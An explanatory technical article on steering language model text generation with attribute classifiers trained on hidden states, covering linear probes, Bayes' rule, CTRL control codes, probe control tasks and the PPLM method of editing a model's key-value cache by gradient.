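# Steering text generation with attribute classifiers on a language model's hidden states

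## Language models, hidden states and attribute classifiers

Steering with attribute classifiers controls the text that a language model generates without changing the model's weights. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Sampling from one produces fluent prose but gives the user little control over its mood or subject. An attribute is a property the user wants the text to have, such as positive sentiment or a scientific topic. An attribute classifier is a second, much smaller model that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute, usually from the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. The best-known early version, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), paired GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, with classifiers about 100,000 times smaller.

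### How a transformer predicts the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ factors into a chain of predictions, each of one token from the tokens before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this left-to-right or autoregressive modelling, and describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models.

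A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. A stack of layers then refines the vector. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

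where $a$ is the attention output, $f$ is the feed-forward output and $h_i^l$ is the token's hidden state at that layer. The running sum that carries a token from its embedding to the last layer is the residual stream. In GPT-2, as *VISIT* (2023) sets out, the model normalises the final token's hidden state at the top layer and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

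*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep different information in different directions. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds to steer the model. The paper does report hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information from the stream.

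Attention is the only step in which one token's hidden state affects another's. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average those tokens' values. It then adds a projection of that average to the current token's residual stream.

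Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so software computes these once and stores them in the key-value cache. To predict the next token, the model then needs only the current token and the cache. Dathathri and colleagues write this as a recurrence,

$$o_{t+1}, H_{t+1} = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, H_t)$$

where $H_t$ holds the cached keys and values of all layers and $o_{t+1}$ is the output from which the model computes its logits. Earlier text therefore influences later text only through $H_t$. Someone who edits the cache changes how the past bears on every later prediction while the visible words stay as they were.

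### What a linear classifier computes

The simplest attribute classifier takes a hidden state $h$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(a \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weight vector $w$ has as many entries as the hidden state, and $b$ is a single number that shifts the threshold. To score a whole passage, a common choice is to average the hidden states of its tokens and classify the average. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a plain account of PPLM by the team behind it, reports that the method's sentiment classifier has 1,025 parameters per class, one weight for each entry of GPT-2's averaged vector plus the shift.

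The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and only the component of $h$ along $w$ affects the score. Two hidden states with the same component along $w$ therefore get the same probability, even if they differ in other directions.

Researchers call such a classifier a probe when they use it mainly to detect what a network represents, and they call its weight vector the probe direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool and reported that linear separability rose steadily with depth in the networks it examined. Modern probes still follow this pattern. For example, *LPASS* (2025) describes a probe after each layer of a language model that predicts one simple characteristic from the hidden states.

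A classifier of this kind also has a gradient, and here the word needs care. In training, the gradient indicates how to change a network's *weights* so that its error falls. In steering, the weights of both the language model and the classifier stay fixed, and the gradient indicates how to change the *activations* so that the classifier's probability rises. For the linear classifier above it has a simple form:

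$$\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid h)}{\partial h} = \bigl(1 - p(a \mid h)\bigr)\, w$$

The gradient of the attribute's log-probability always points along $w$, and it shrinks as that probability approaches 1. For example, a classifier with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$ gives the attribute a probability of 27 per cent at the hidden state $h = (0, 1)$. The gradient there is about $(1.46, -0.73)$. Adding half of it to $h$ gives about $(0.73, 0.63)$, where the probability is 70 per cent.

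When the classifier takes its input from a late layer but the change happens at an earlier layer or in the key-value cache, the gradient has to pass backwards through the computation in between. That computation is non-linear, so the best direction at the earlier point depends on the text and may be quite different from $w$.

### Three measures

A large push can wreck the text, so steering experiments need some measure of damage. KL divergence compares two probability distributions. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over the next token,

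$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and grows as $q$ puts weight on tokens that are improbable under $p$. Swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the value. If the unmodified model $p$ splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the steered model $q$ splits it 90 to 10, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.37 with natural logarithms, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 0.51.

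Perplexity is a score for finished text, calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gave every token in a passage a probability of one in twenty, the passage's perplexity would be 20. People usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but the two are only loosely related. Dathathri and colleagues used GPT, an older model, to score text from GPT-2 and from CTRL, a larger model described below. GPT-2's text had an average perplexity of 39.9 and CTRL's had 24.5, yet human annotators rated them almost equally fluent, at 3.60 and 3.63 out of 5. CTRL's sampling method nearly always picks the most likely token, which probably explains much of the difference in perplexity.

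The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a random text with the attribute a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because only the ranking counts, a classifier that gave 0.51 to every text with the attribute and 0.49 to every other text would have an AUROC of 1. It would detect the attribute perfectly, but its probabilities would be nearly useless for the calculation that follows.

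### The control problem and Bayes' rule

A user who wants positive text wants samples from $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of texts given that they have attribute $a$. An ordinary language model supplies only $p(x)$. The two are connected by the definition of conditional probability, which allows two ways of writing the joint probability of a text and an attribute:

$$p(x, a) = p(a)\,p(x \mid a) = p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

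Division by $p(a)$ gives

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The overall frequency of the attribute, $p(a)$, is the same for every text, so it does not affect which texts are more probable. $p(x \mid a)$ is therefore proportional to the product of the language model's probability, $p(x)$, and the attribute classifier's probability, $p(a \mid x)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient of $\log p(x \mid a)$ is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ plus that of $\log p(a \mid x)$.

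The second factor, the classifier, can be small because it only has to return one number for an existing text, whereas the language model must spread probability over every possible continuation. Uber's team argue that recognising political speech is easier than writing it, especially when the classifier starts from the representations of a pretrained language model. A thousand or so parameters are enough largely because the language model has already used hundreds of millions of others to turn the text into a useful vector. The usual counts of the classifier's parameters leave those out.

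The obvious way to sample from the product is rejection: generate a text, run the classifier, and start again if the attribute is missing. The number of attempts depends on how common the attribute is. Annotators in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues found that 11.1 per cent of unmodified GPT-2 samples were already on the requested topic, so a perfect filter would need about nine attempts per success. The number multiplies when a user combines attributes. Three independent ones at that rate would need more than 700 attempts, and a rare attribute can need as many by itself. Uber's account warns that rejection may take exponentially long and compares it to waiting for monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare, a comparison that overstates the difficulty for common attributes.

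### Plug and play, from images to text

A way around rejection came from image generation. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, joined a generator network, which turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, to a separate image classifier that they called the condition network. Their procedure starts from some code, generates the picture, classifies it, and passes the gradient for the wanted class $y$ back through the classifier and the generator to the code. The code then moves a small step, and the cycle repeats:

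$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(h_t)}{\partial h_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid h_t)}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

Here $h$ is the image code. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the code towards those of ordinary pictures of any kind, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the class, and the last term adds random noise for variety. Apart from the noise, this is Bayes' rule in gradient form. Nguyen and colleagues approximated the gradient of $\log p(h)$ with a network trained to remove noise from codes.

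Both factors were necessary. Methods that follow the classifier alone, with $\epsilon_1 = 0$ and no other model of realistic images, produce "fooling" pictures, which people cannot recognise but the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence. An earlier version with a generator but no learned model of the codes produced realistic images that nearly all had the same composition.

Bayes' rule requires $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ to be equal. Nguyen and colleagues let them differ because the results looked better, and steering methods for text do the same. This makes the steering strength adjustable, but the samples no longer come exactly from $p(x \mid a)$. At best, they come from a distribution that gives the classifier more or less weight than Bayes' rule does.

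The design was attractive because the condition network could be swapped. With a generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection and a classifier for 205 kinds of scene, the system produced images of alleys and hotel rooms, categories the generator had never trained on. Using an image-captioning network instead of a classifier worked less well. Image quality dropped and some fooling images reappeared, which Nguyen and colleagues attributed partly to the captioning network being easy to fool.

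Words are discrete, so text can't be changed in small steps the way image codes can. A language model's hidden states are continuous, so Dathathri and colleagues took their gradient steps there. Jason Yosinski worked on both this project and the image project.

### Retraining with control codes

The main alternative in 2019 was to learn $p(x \mid a)$ outright. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters on text in which each sequence began with a control code, a label for the kind of source it came from. The training objective was ordinary next-token prediction with the code $c$ as part of the context:

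$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

A user then steers generation by choosing the code, without a classifier or gradients. Given the opening words "A knife", the code Horror produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while Reviews produced a satisfied customer's rating of 4.0. The user can also set the sentiment by adding a rating of 5.0 or 1.0 after Reviews.

Training CTRL took 140 GB of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised processors, and the set of codes is largely fixed afterwards. When Dathathri and colleagues compared CTRL with their own method on seven topics, they found matching codes for five and none for military or space. Users can still invent some new codes, because many training documents carried their web address as a code and users can make up addresses in the same style. For a made-up CNN address about a US president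 meeting a British prime minister, changing the year from 2007 to 2018 changed the leaders in the text from Bush and Blair to Trump and May. Steering for an attribute that no label or address in the data tracks would require more training.

Keskar and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule in the opposite direction. They used $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$ to rank the sources most likely to contain a given sentence, so a conditional language model can also act as a classifier. Small changes to the sentence could change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations.

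A program can use a separate classifier to bring $p(a \mid x)$ into a fixed language model's generation in two ways. It can change the model's activations by following the classifier's gradient, so that the model computes its next prediction from the changed activations. Or it can leave the activations alone and multiply the probability of each candidate token by the classifier's probability that the text has the attribute with that token added.

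## Training a classifier on hidden states

Following a classifier's gradient and reweighting candidate tokens both require a trained classifier. Training starts with labeled texts, such as film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. The language model processes each text with its weights frozen, and the program saves the hidden states from a chosen layer. The program then reduces each text's hidden states to one vector and fits the classifier to these vectors and their labels. The language model has to process each text only once, so trying several classifiers on the saved vectors takes little extra compute.

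### The PPLM sentiment classifier

Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on SST-5, a collection of sentences from film reviews with labels on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. For a text of $n$ tokens they averaged GPT-2's output vectors,

$$\bar{o} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

and a single layer with a softmax turned the average into a probability for each class $c$:

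$$p(c \mid \bar{o}) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot \bar{o} + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot \bar{o} + b_k)}$$

Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, followed this recipe with DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They fitted the weights by minimising the cross-entropy, which for $N$ texts with labels $y_j$ is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid \bar{o}_j)$$

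A text adds 0 to the sum if the classifier gives the text's true label a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives that label a probability of one half, and 1.61 if it spreads its probability evenly over the five classes.

The layer has $e \times a + a$ parameters, where $e$ is the length of the vector and $a$ is the number of classes. Uber AI's code uses $e = 1{,}024$ and $a = 5$, which gives 5,125 parameters. GPT-2 medium has 345 million, about 67,000 times as many.

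A classifier this small is not especially accurate on SST-5. Madotto and colleagues report an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 47.0 out of 100 on test sentences. The best system they cite reached only 55.5, so the five-point scale is hard for larger models too. The same kind of classifier scored 90.7 on news topics with four classes. Steering uses only the two extreme sentiment classes, so confusing neutral with mildly positive probably does little harm.

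Having five classes also changes the gradient. In the two-class case it always points along one weight vector, but here it is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c \mid \bar{o})}{\partial \bar{o}} = w_c - \sum_k p(k \mid \bar{o})\, w_k$$

The steering direction depends on how the classifier currently labels the text. If the label is very negative, steering towards "very positive" follows the difference between the weights for those two classes. If the label is mildly positive, steering follows whatever separates strong praise from mild praise in the training data.

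### Pooling and the choice of layer

Averaging over tokens, or mean pooling, prevents a single odd word from deciding the score. The drawback during generation is that each new token has less influence on the score as the text grows. The hundredth token, for example, makes up only a hundredth of the average.

The alternative is to use the hidden state of the last token alone, since that is the only token that can draw on the whole text. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers for steering, uses this method throughout. But the last token may be a full stop or part of a word, and its hidden state has to help predict what comes next as well as represent the text so far.

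A classifier on the final layer has a gradient for every layer below it, while in a single pass over a text, a classifier on layer 12 has none for layers 13 and up. The final layer is a poor place to change the hidden state, because no attention head computes keys or values from that layer's output. A vector added there affects only the current prediction, whereas one added at a middle layer also enters the key-value cache of the layers above. A direction to be added at a middle layer should come from a classifier trained at that layer, because a direction that separates two classes at one depth may not separate them at another.

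Researchers often train a classifier at every layer and keep the one that does best on texts set aside for validation. Gao and colleagues did this for six language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. Their classifiers averaged 81.9 per cent accuracy over all layers and 86.6 per cent at the chosen layer. The gain varies by attribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the best layer raised accuracy from an average of 91.9 per cent to 94.2 per cent for sentiment, and from 80.0 to 88.6 per cent on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements.

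### More dimensions than examples

If a hidden state has 1,024 entries and there are only a few hundred training texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The cross-entropy then has no minimum, because doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training.

The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights, known as ridge or L2 regularisation. For two classes with labels $y_j = \pm 1$, Gao and colleagues minimise

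$$L_\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_j(w \cdot x_j + b)}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy again. The vector $x_j$ is the hidden state after standardisation, which subtracts each entry's mean over the training texts and divides by its standard deviation. Without this step, a few entries with very large variance could dominate the choice of $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues pick the $\lambda$ with the best validation accuracy and refit on the training and validation texts together. They then divide each weight by its entry's standard deviation to convert $w$ back into a direction in the original space.

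Tuning the penalty in this way raised accuracy at the chosen layer by 3.1 percentage points over a preset penalty. The tuned classifier was 4.0 points more accurate than one based on the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of texts with the attribute minus the average of texts without it. Gao and colleagues also tested xRFM, a more elaborate non-linear classifier, but it was no more accurate on these datasets, reaching 86.4 per cent against 86.6 for the tuned linear classifier.

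For steering, the direction of $w$ matters as well as the classifier's accuracy. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training texts, refitted the classifier and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the preset one. In their simple approximation, two classifiers trained on separate samples have a cosine similarity of about $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the length of a learned weight vector along the true direction and $\sigma$ is its length in random directions at right angles to it. The similarity is 0.9 when $\alpha$ is three times $\sigma$. The mean difference was even more stable, though less accurate. The most accurate direction is often not the one that steers best.

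A new classifier usually requires a new search for the right steering strength. Dathathri and colleagues released two versions of their language model and classifier, and they warn that the best settings differ by roughly a factor of 5 between the versions.

### Control tasks

A classifier with hidden layers of its own can fit more complicated patterns than a linear one, and its gradient can change direction from one hidden state to another. The steering method K-Steering uses a multi-layer classifier for that reason. The extra capacity makes high accuracy harder to interpret, because the classifier may have memorised the labels.

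Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by memorising words. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model built on recurrent networks. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

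| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, as did the right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights similar to Gao and colleagues' ridge term. Dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training and was then the most popular safeguard, did not reliably help.

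The control task also complicates the choice of layer. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer, which would explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on a random control task reflects only the probe. The paper's own method scored 74.5 per cent on such a task, which would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because hidden states encode word identity, which is much of what a probe needs to learn random labels tied to words. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same hidden states.

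Sentiment labels belong to whole texts, so assigning each word a random label won't work. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels among its examples and averaged the results of ten repetitions. Shuffling shows how well a classifier can do when the labels mean nothing. Its accuracy on new texts should be no better than chance, so the test can reveal little besides a leak between training and test data.

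### How an accurate classifier can mislead

A classifier can learn a feature that merely accompanies the attribute. Gao and colleagues, for example, use one dataset of news headlines in which the sarcastic ones come from The Onion and the rest from HuffPost. Their classifier identifies the sarcastic headlines from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states with 93.4 per cent accuracy, but some of that accuracy may come from recognising a publication's house style. Steering with this classifier could then produce text that sounds like The Onion without being sarcastic.

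Length is another possible shortcut. Mean pooling over $n$ tokens gives the first token's hidden state a weight of $1/n$. If that state differs consistently from the others, the text's length can be inferred from the average. A classifier trained on short praise and long complaints could then learn to detect length instead of sentiment.

A random control does not rule out such shortcuts, because the hidden states do encode house style and length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. A better control targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Hidden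 states from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, which kept the link between label and position but broke any other link between the labels and the hidden states. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a sentiment classifier would shuffle labels among texts of similar length or on the same topic.

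Even a classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts may fail on text unlike its training data. Dathathri and colleagues trained theirs on film reviews and used it to steer continuations of openings such as "The potato" and "The country". They take its success as evidence that the gradients remain useful outside the training domain. However, the positive continuation of "The chicken" reads like a restaurant review, and that of "The country" like an advertisement for a painting event. The classifier may have promoted the style of reviews and publicity along with the sentiment, though a couple of samples are too few to be sure.

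Testing with a second classifier, trained on other data, gives a rough measure of the problem. The steering classifiers classified 73 per cent of the responses that Madotto and colleagues generated with PPLM as having the wanted attribute. For separately trained classifiers, the paper reports an average of only 50 per cent, although the scores it lists for five individual attributes average 65. Part of the gap arises because they generated ten candidates for each response and kept the one that the steering classifier rated best. The second sentiment classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, but the second topic classifier was not fully independent because it was trained on another portion of the same news dataset.

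During generation, the classifier must also score unfinished text. After "The film was not", the next word could make the sentence positive or negative, and a classifier trained only on complete reviews has not been trained to score such openings. SST-5 partly avoids this problem because it also labels phrases within sentences, which is why Madotto and colleagues report 318,582 training examples. But few of those phrases are cut off the way a half-written sentence is. Some later methods train the classifier on prefixes of the labelled texts instead.

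Finally, steering produces hidden states unlike any in the training data. In Uber AI's code, the classifier scores the average hidden state over the text so far plus one hypothetical next token. That token's embedding is an average of all the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, which doesn't occur in real text. The code also includes a reminder to check that the hidden states are normalised in the same way as those the classifier was trained on.

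The classifier's score is least trustworthy when the program optimises it directly. Gao and colleagues chose the size of each step so that the probability would reach 0.9999, or 0.0001 when steering away from the attribute, and reported reaching the target in every setting they list. This is almost certain with a linear classifier, because a long enough step along $w$ can produce any score. Step lengths were typically between about 4 and 12, but the longest was 249, and they acknowledge that reaching the target score does not guarantee good text. Dathathri and colleagues expected unchecked gradient steps to lead quickly to the textual equivalent of fooling images.

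## Changing cached activations by gradient: the PPLM algorithm

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) is meant to prevent such failures by adjusting GPT-2's key-value cache along two gradients at once before drawing each new token. One gradient raises the probability of the attribute, and the other keeps the predictions close to those of the unmodified model. The attribute's probability comes from an attribute model, which can be a classifier trained on hidden states or just a list of topic words.

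### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far is $x_0, \dots, x_t$ and the cache $H_t$ holds the keys and values of every token before $x_t$. In Uber AI's code, choosing the next token takes six steps:

1. The unmodified model processes the visible text and returns its next-token distribution $p_{t+1}$, which the program keeps for comparison.
2. The program creates a change to the cache, $\Delta H_t$, that starts at zero. The model processes $x_t$ with the cache $H_t + \Delta H_t$ and returns a modified distribution $\tilde p_{t+1}$.
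3. The attribute model turns this result into a log-probability for the attribute.
4. A backward pass computes how that log-probability depends on each number in the cache, and the program updates $\Delta H_t$.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, without resetting $\Delta H_t$, until it has made between 3 and 10 updates.
6. The model processes $x_t$ once more with the final cache. The program mixes the resulting distribution with $p_{t+1}$ and draws a token from the ten most probable.

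The update in step 4 is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much normalisation evens out large and small gradients, with a separate norm for each layer of GPT-2. When $\gamma = 1$, every step has length $\alpha$ in every layer, however small the gradient, so the steps don't shrink as the attribute's probability approaches 1, as they would without normalisation.

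The changes are small. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used ten updates with $\alpha = 0.03$, so the cache of each layer moves by at most 0.3 per generated token. GPT-2 medium stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or about 41,000 for a text of 20 tokens. A move of 0.3 therefore changes these numbers by about 0.0015 each (root mean square).

Unlike the image procedure of Nguyen and colleagues, PPLM's update has no noise term, so all its randomness comes from sampling the token after the update. PPLM is better understood as a short optimisation before each token than as an exact sampler from $p(x \mid a)$.

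### Why only the cache changes

Earlier text influences later predictions only through the cache, so changing the cache is enough to steer later predictions. This also takes relatively little computation, because the model has to reprocess only the latest token after each update.

Changing a key alters how strongly later tokens attend to an earlier token, and changing a value alters what that token contributes to their hidden states. Dathathri and colleagues describe this as a gradual reinterpretation of the past. For example, when they steered the opening "The food is awful" towards positive sentiment, the continuation began "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!" and became a rave review of a rock musical. The word "awful" remained in the text, but the model computed the continuation from altered keys and values.

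In the code, the changed cache carries over to the next token, along with the latest token's entry, which the model computed while attending to the changed entries. Steering can therefore build up over a passage. With classifiers, Dathathri and colleagues change the whole cache. With word lists, they change only the entries of the five most recent tokens, which they found made the text more fluent. The copy of Uber AI's code on Hugging Face appears to reverse this window, because its mask selects the five oldest positions. The published experiments may not have shared this error, since Dathathri and colleagues keep the paper's code in a separate folder.

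### Steering with a list of words

The simplest attribute model needs no training. The user lists words that belong to a topic, and the attribute's log-probability is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log S, \qquad S = \sum_{i} \tilde p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

The list for science has about 50 words, including "experiment", "laws" and "research". Uber AI's code ignores any listed word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. The code combines topics by adding the log-probabilities of several lists, and it can add a classifier's log-probability too.

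The formula treats the chance that the next word is on the list as the probability that the text is about the topic. This is crude, but its gradient has a useful property. For a listed word $v$, the derivative of $\log S$ with respect to that word's logit is

$$\tilde p_{t+1}(v)\left(\frac{1}{S} - 1\right)$$

Suppose three of the listed words have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 of coming next, and the rest have negligible probabilities. Then $S = 0.04$, and the derivatives are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.24. The word that best fits the context gets the largest push, so the language model's probabilities still influence which topic word appears.

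The same property probably encourages repetition. Once "experiment" has appeared in a text, a language model often gives it a higher probability of recurring, so it receives a larger share of the next push. When Dathathri and colleagues raised the step size to 0.05 for the opening "The potato" and the topic science, the text soon consisted of the word "experiment" over and over.

PPLM changes the cached activations by backpropagating through the model, so it also affects words that are not on its list. One science passage contained "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws". In *Plug-in Language Model*, Yang, Ma and Cheng (2024) tested for this effect by counting words from a second topical list that PPLM did not use. PPLM's passages contained 0.69 of these words on average, compared with 0.37 for unmodified GPT-2. Words on PPLM's own list increased much more, from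 0.44 to 2.58 per passage.

A passage about science should contain some science words, but not at every position. For word lists, the program therefore divides by the largest gradient norm so far in the passage instead of the current norm. With $\gamma = 1.5$, a largest norm of 4 and a current norm of 1, the step has length $\alpha/8$. Dividing by the current norm would have given a step of length $\alpha$.

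### Steering with a classifier

A classifier that reads hidden states can score a next word only after the language model has processed it. But drawing that word at random blocks the gradient, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the drawn word the same or switches it to a different one. REINFORCE, a standard solution, estimates a gradient from the scores of many random draws. Another, the Gumbel-softmax trick, replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. Dathathri and colleagues expected both to converge more slowly than their own solution, a "soft" next token.

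Its embedding is a probability-weighted average over the vocabulary:

$$\tilde e = \sum_{v} \tilde p_{t+1}(v)\, E_v$$

Here $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The language model processes $\tilde e$ like an ordinary token's embedding. Every operation from the cache to the classifier's score is then differentiable, so the gradient can reach the cache.

This estimate is biased because the program scores a single soft token, which is an average of the possible next words, when it should score each real word and then take the average. Suppose two words are equally likely, and the classifier would give the attribute a probability of 0.99 after one and 0.50 after the other. The average is about 0.75. Even if everything between the embedding and a linear classifier's final sigmoid were linear, the classifier would give the soft token a probability of about 0.91. The language model is far from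 linear, so the real error could be larger and go in either direction.

Uber AI's code also blocks the gradient through the current token's own hidden state, and the model processes the soft token with the unmodified cache. The classifier can therefore influence the cache only through the probabilities of the next token. This prevents the most direct way of fooling the classifier, which is to change the cache so that the score rises without making different words more likely.

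Each update optimises the score only one token ahead, so it favours words that raise the score immediately, even if a different word would have led to a better sentence. Because the classifier averages over tokens, the gradient shrinks as the text grows, but normalisation with $\gamma = 1$ restores the step to its full length.

PPLM can also steer text away from an attribute. To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on toxic comments and moved the cached activations against its gradient.

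### Keeping the text fluent

PPLM has two terms that keep generation close to the unmodified model. Without them, steering towards positivity can produce text such as "great great great great great", an example from Uber's account.

The KL penalty changes the quantity that the program increases in step 4 to

$$\log p(a \mid x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_{t+1} \,\|\, p_{t+1})$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$.

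A weight of 0.01 is very small by the standard of Bayes' rule. If the program could choose any next-token distribution $q$, the best compromise between the average log-probability of the attribute and the penalty would be

$$q(v) \propto p_{t+1}(v)\; p(a \mid x, v)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it raises the classifier's probability to the hundredth power. Suppose one word would raise that probability from 0.80 to 0.82 and another would leave it at 0.80. Bayes' rule would increase the first word's probability relative to the second's by 2.5 per cent, whereas the hundredth power would multiply it by about 12.

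PPLM's objective only approximately has this form, and a few small gradient steps don't bring the activations near its optimum. Taking so few steps therefore probably protects fluency more than the penalty does. The penalty matters most when the classifier's gradient is weak, because it then makes up more of the combined gradient and can turn the step back towards the original predictions. This happens when the classifier is already nearly certain or the text is long.

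The other term, geometric-mean fusion, leaves the cache alone. It mixes the modified and unmodified distributions just before the program draws a token:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\; \tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\eta}\; p_{t+1}^{\,1-\eta}$$

The number $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the exponent $\eta$ to 1 would give the modified distribution, and setting it to 0 would give the original one. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of $\eta$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well.

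For example, suppose the unmodified model gives three possible tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the modified model gives them (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and $\eta = 0.9$. The products are about $0.2^{0.9} \times 0.6^{0.1} = 0.223$ for the first token, 0.300 for the second and 0.426 for the third. They add up to 0.949, and dividing by this total gives (0.235, 0.316, 0.449). The third token's probability is about a tenth lower than under the modified model.

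Fusion suppresses improbable tokens more strongly, but still not by much. If the unmodified model had given the third token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the token's product would still have been 0.21. An arithmetic mean with the same weights would have suppressed it even less, giving 0.45.

Both terms compare the modified model with an unmodified model that has processed the *steered* text. If that text is already repetitive, the unmodified model may also give more repetition a high probability, and neither term will help much. PPLM therefore also generates several complete passages, discards the repetitive ones and ranks the rest by the attribute model's score.

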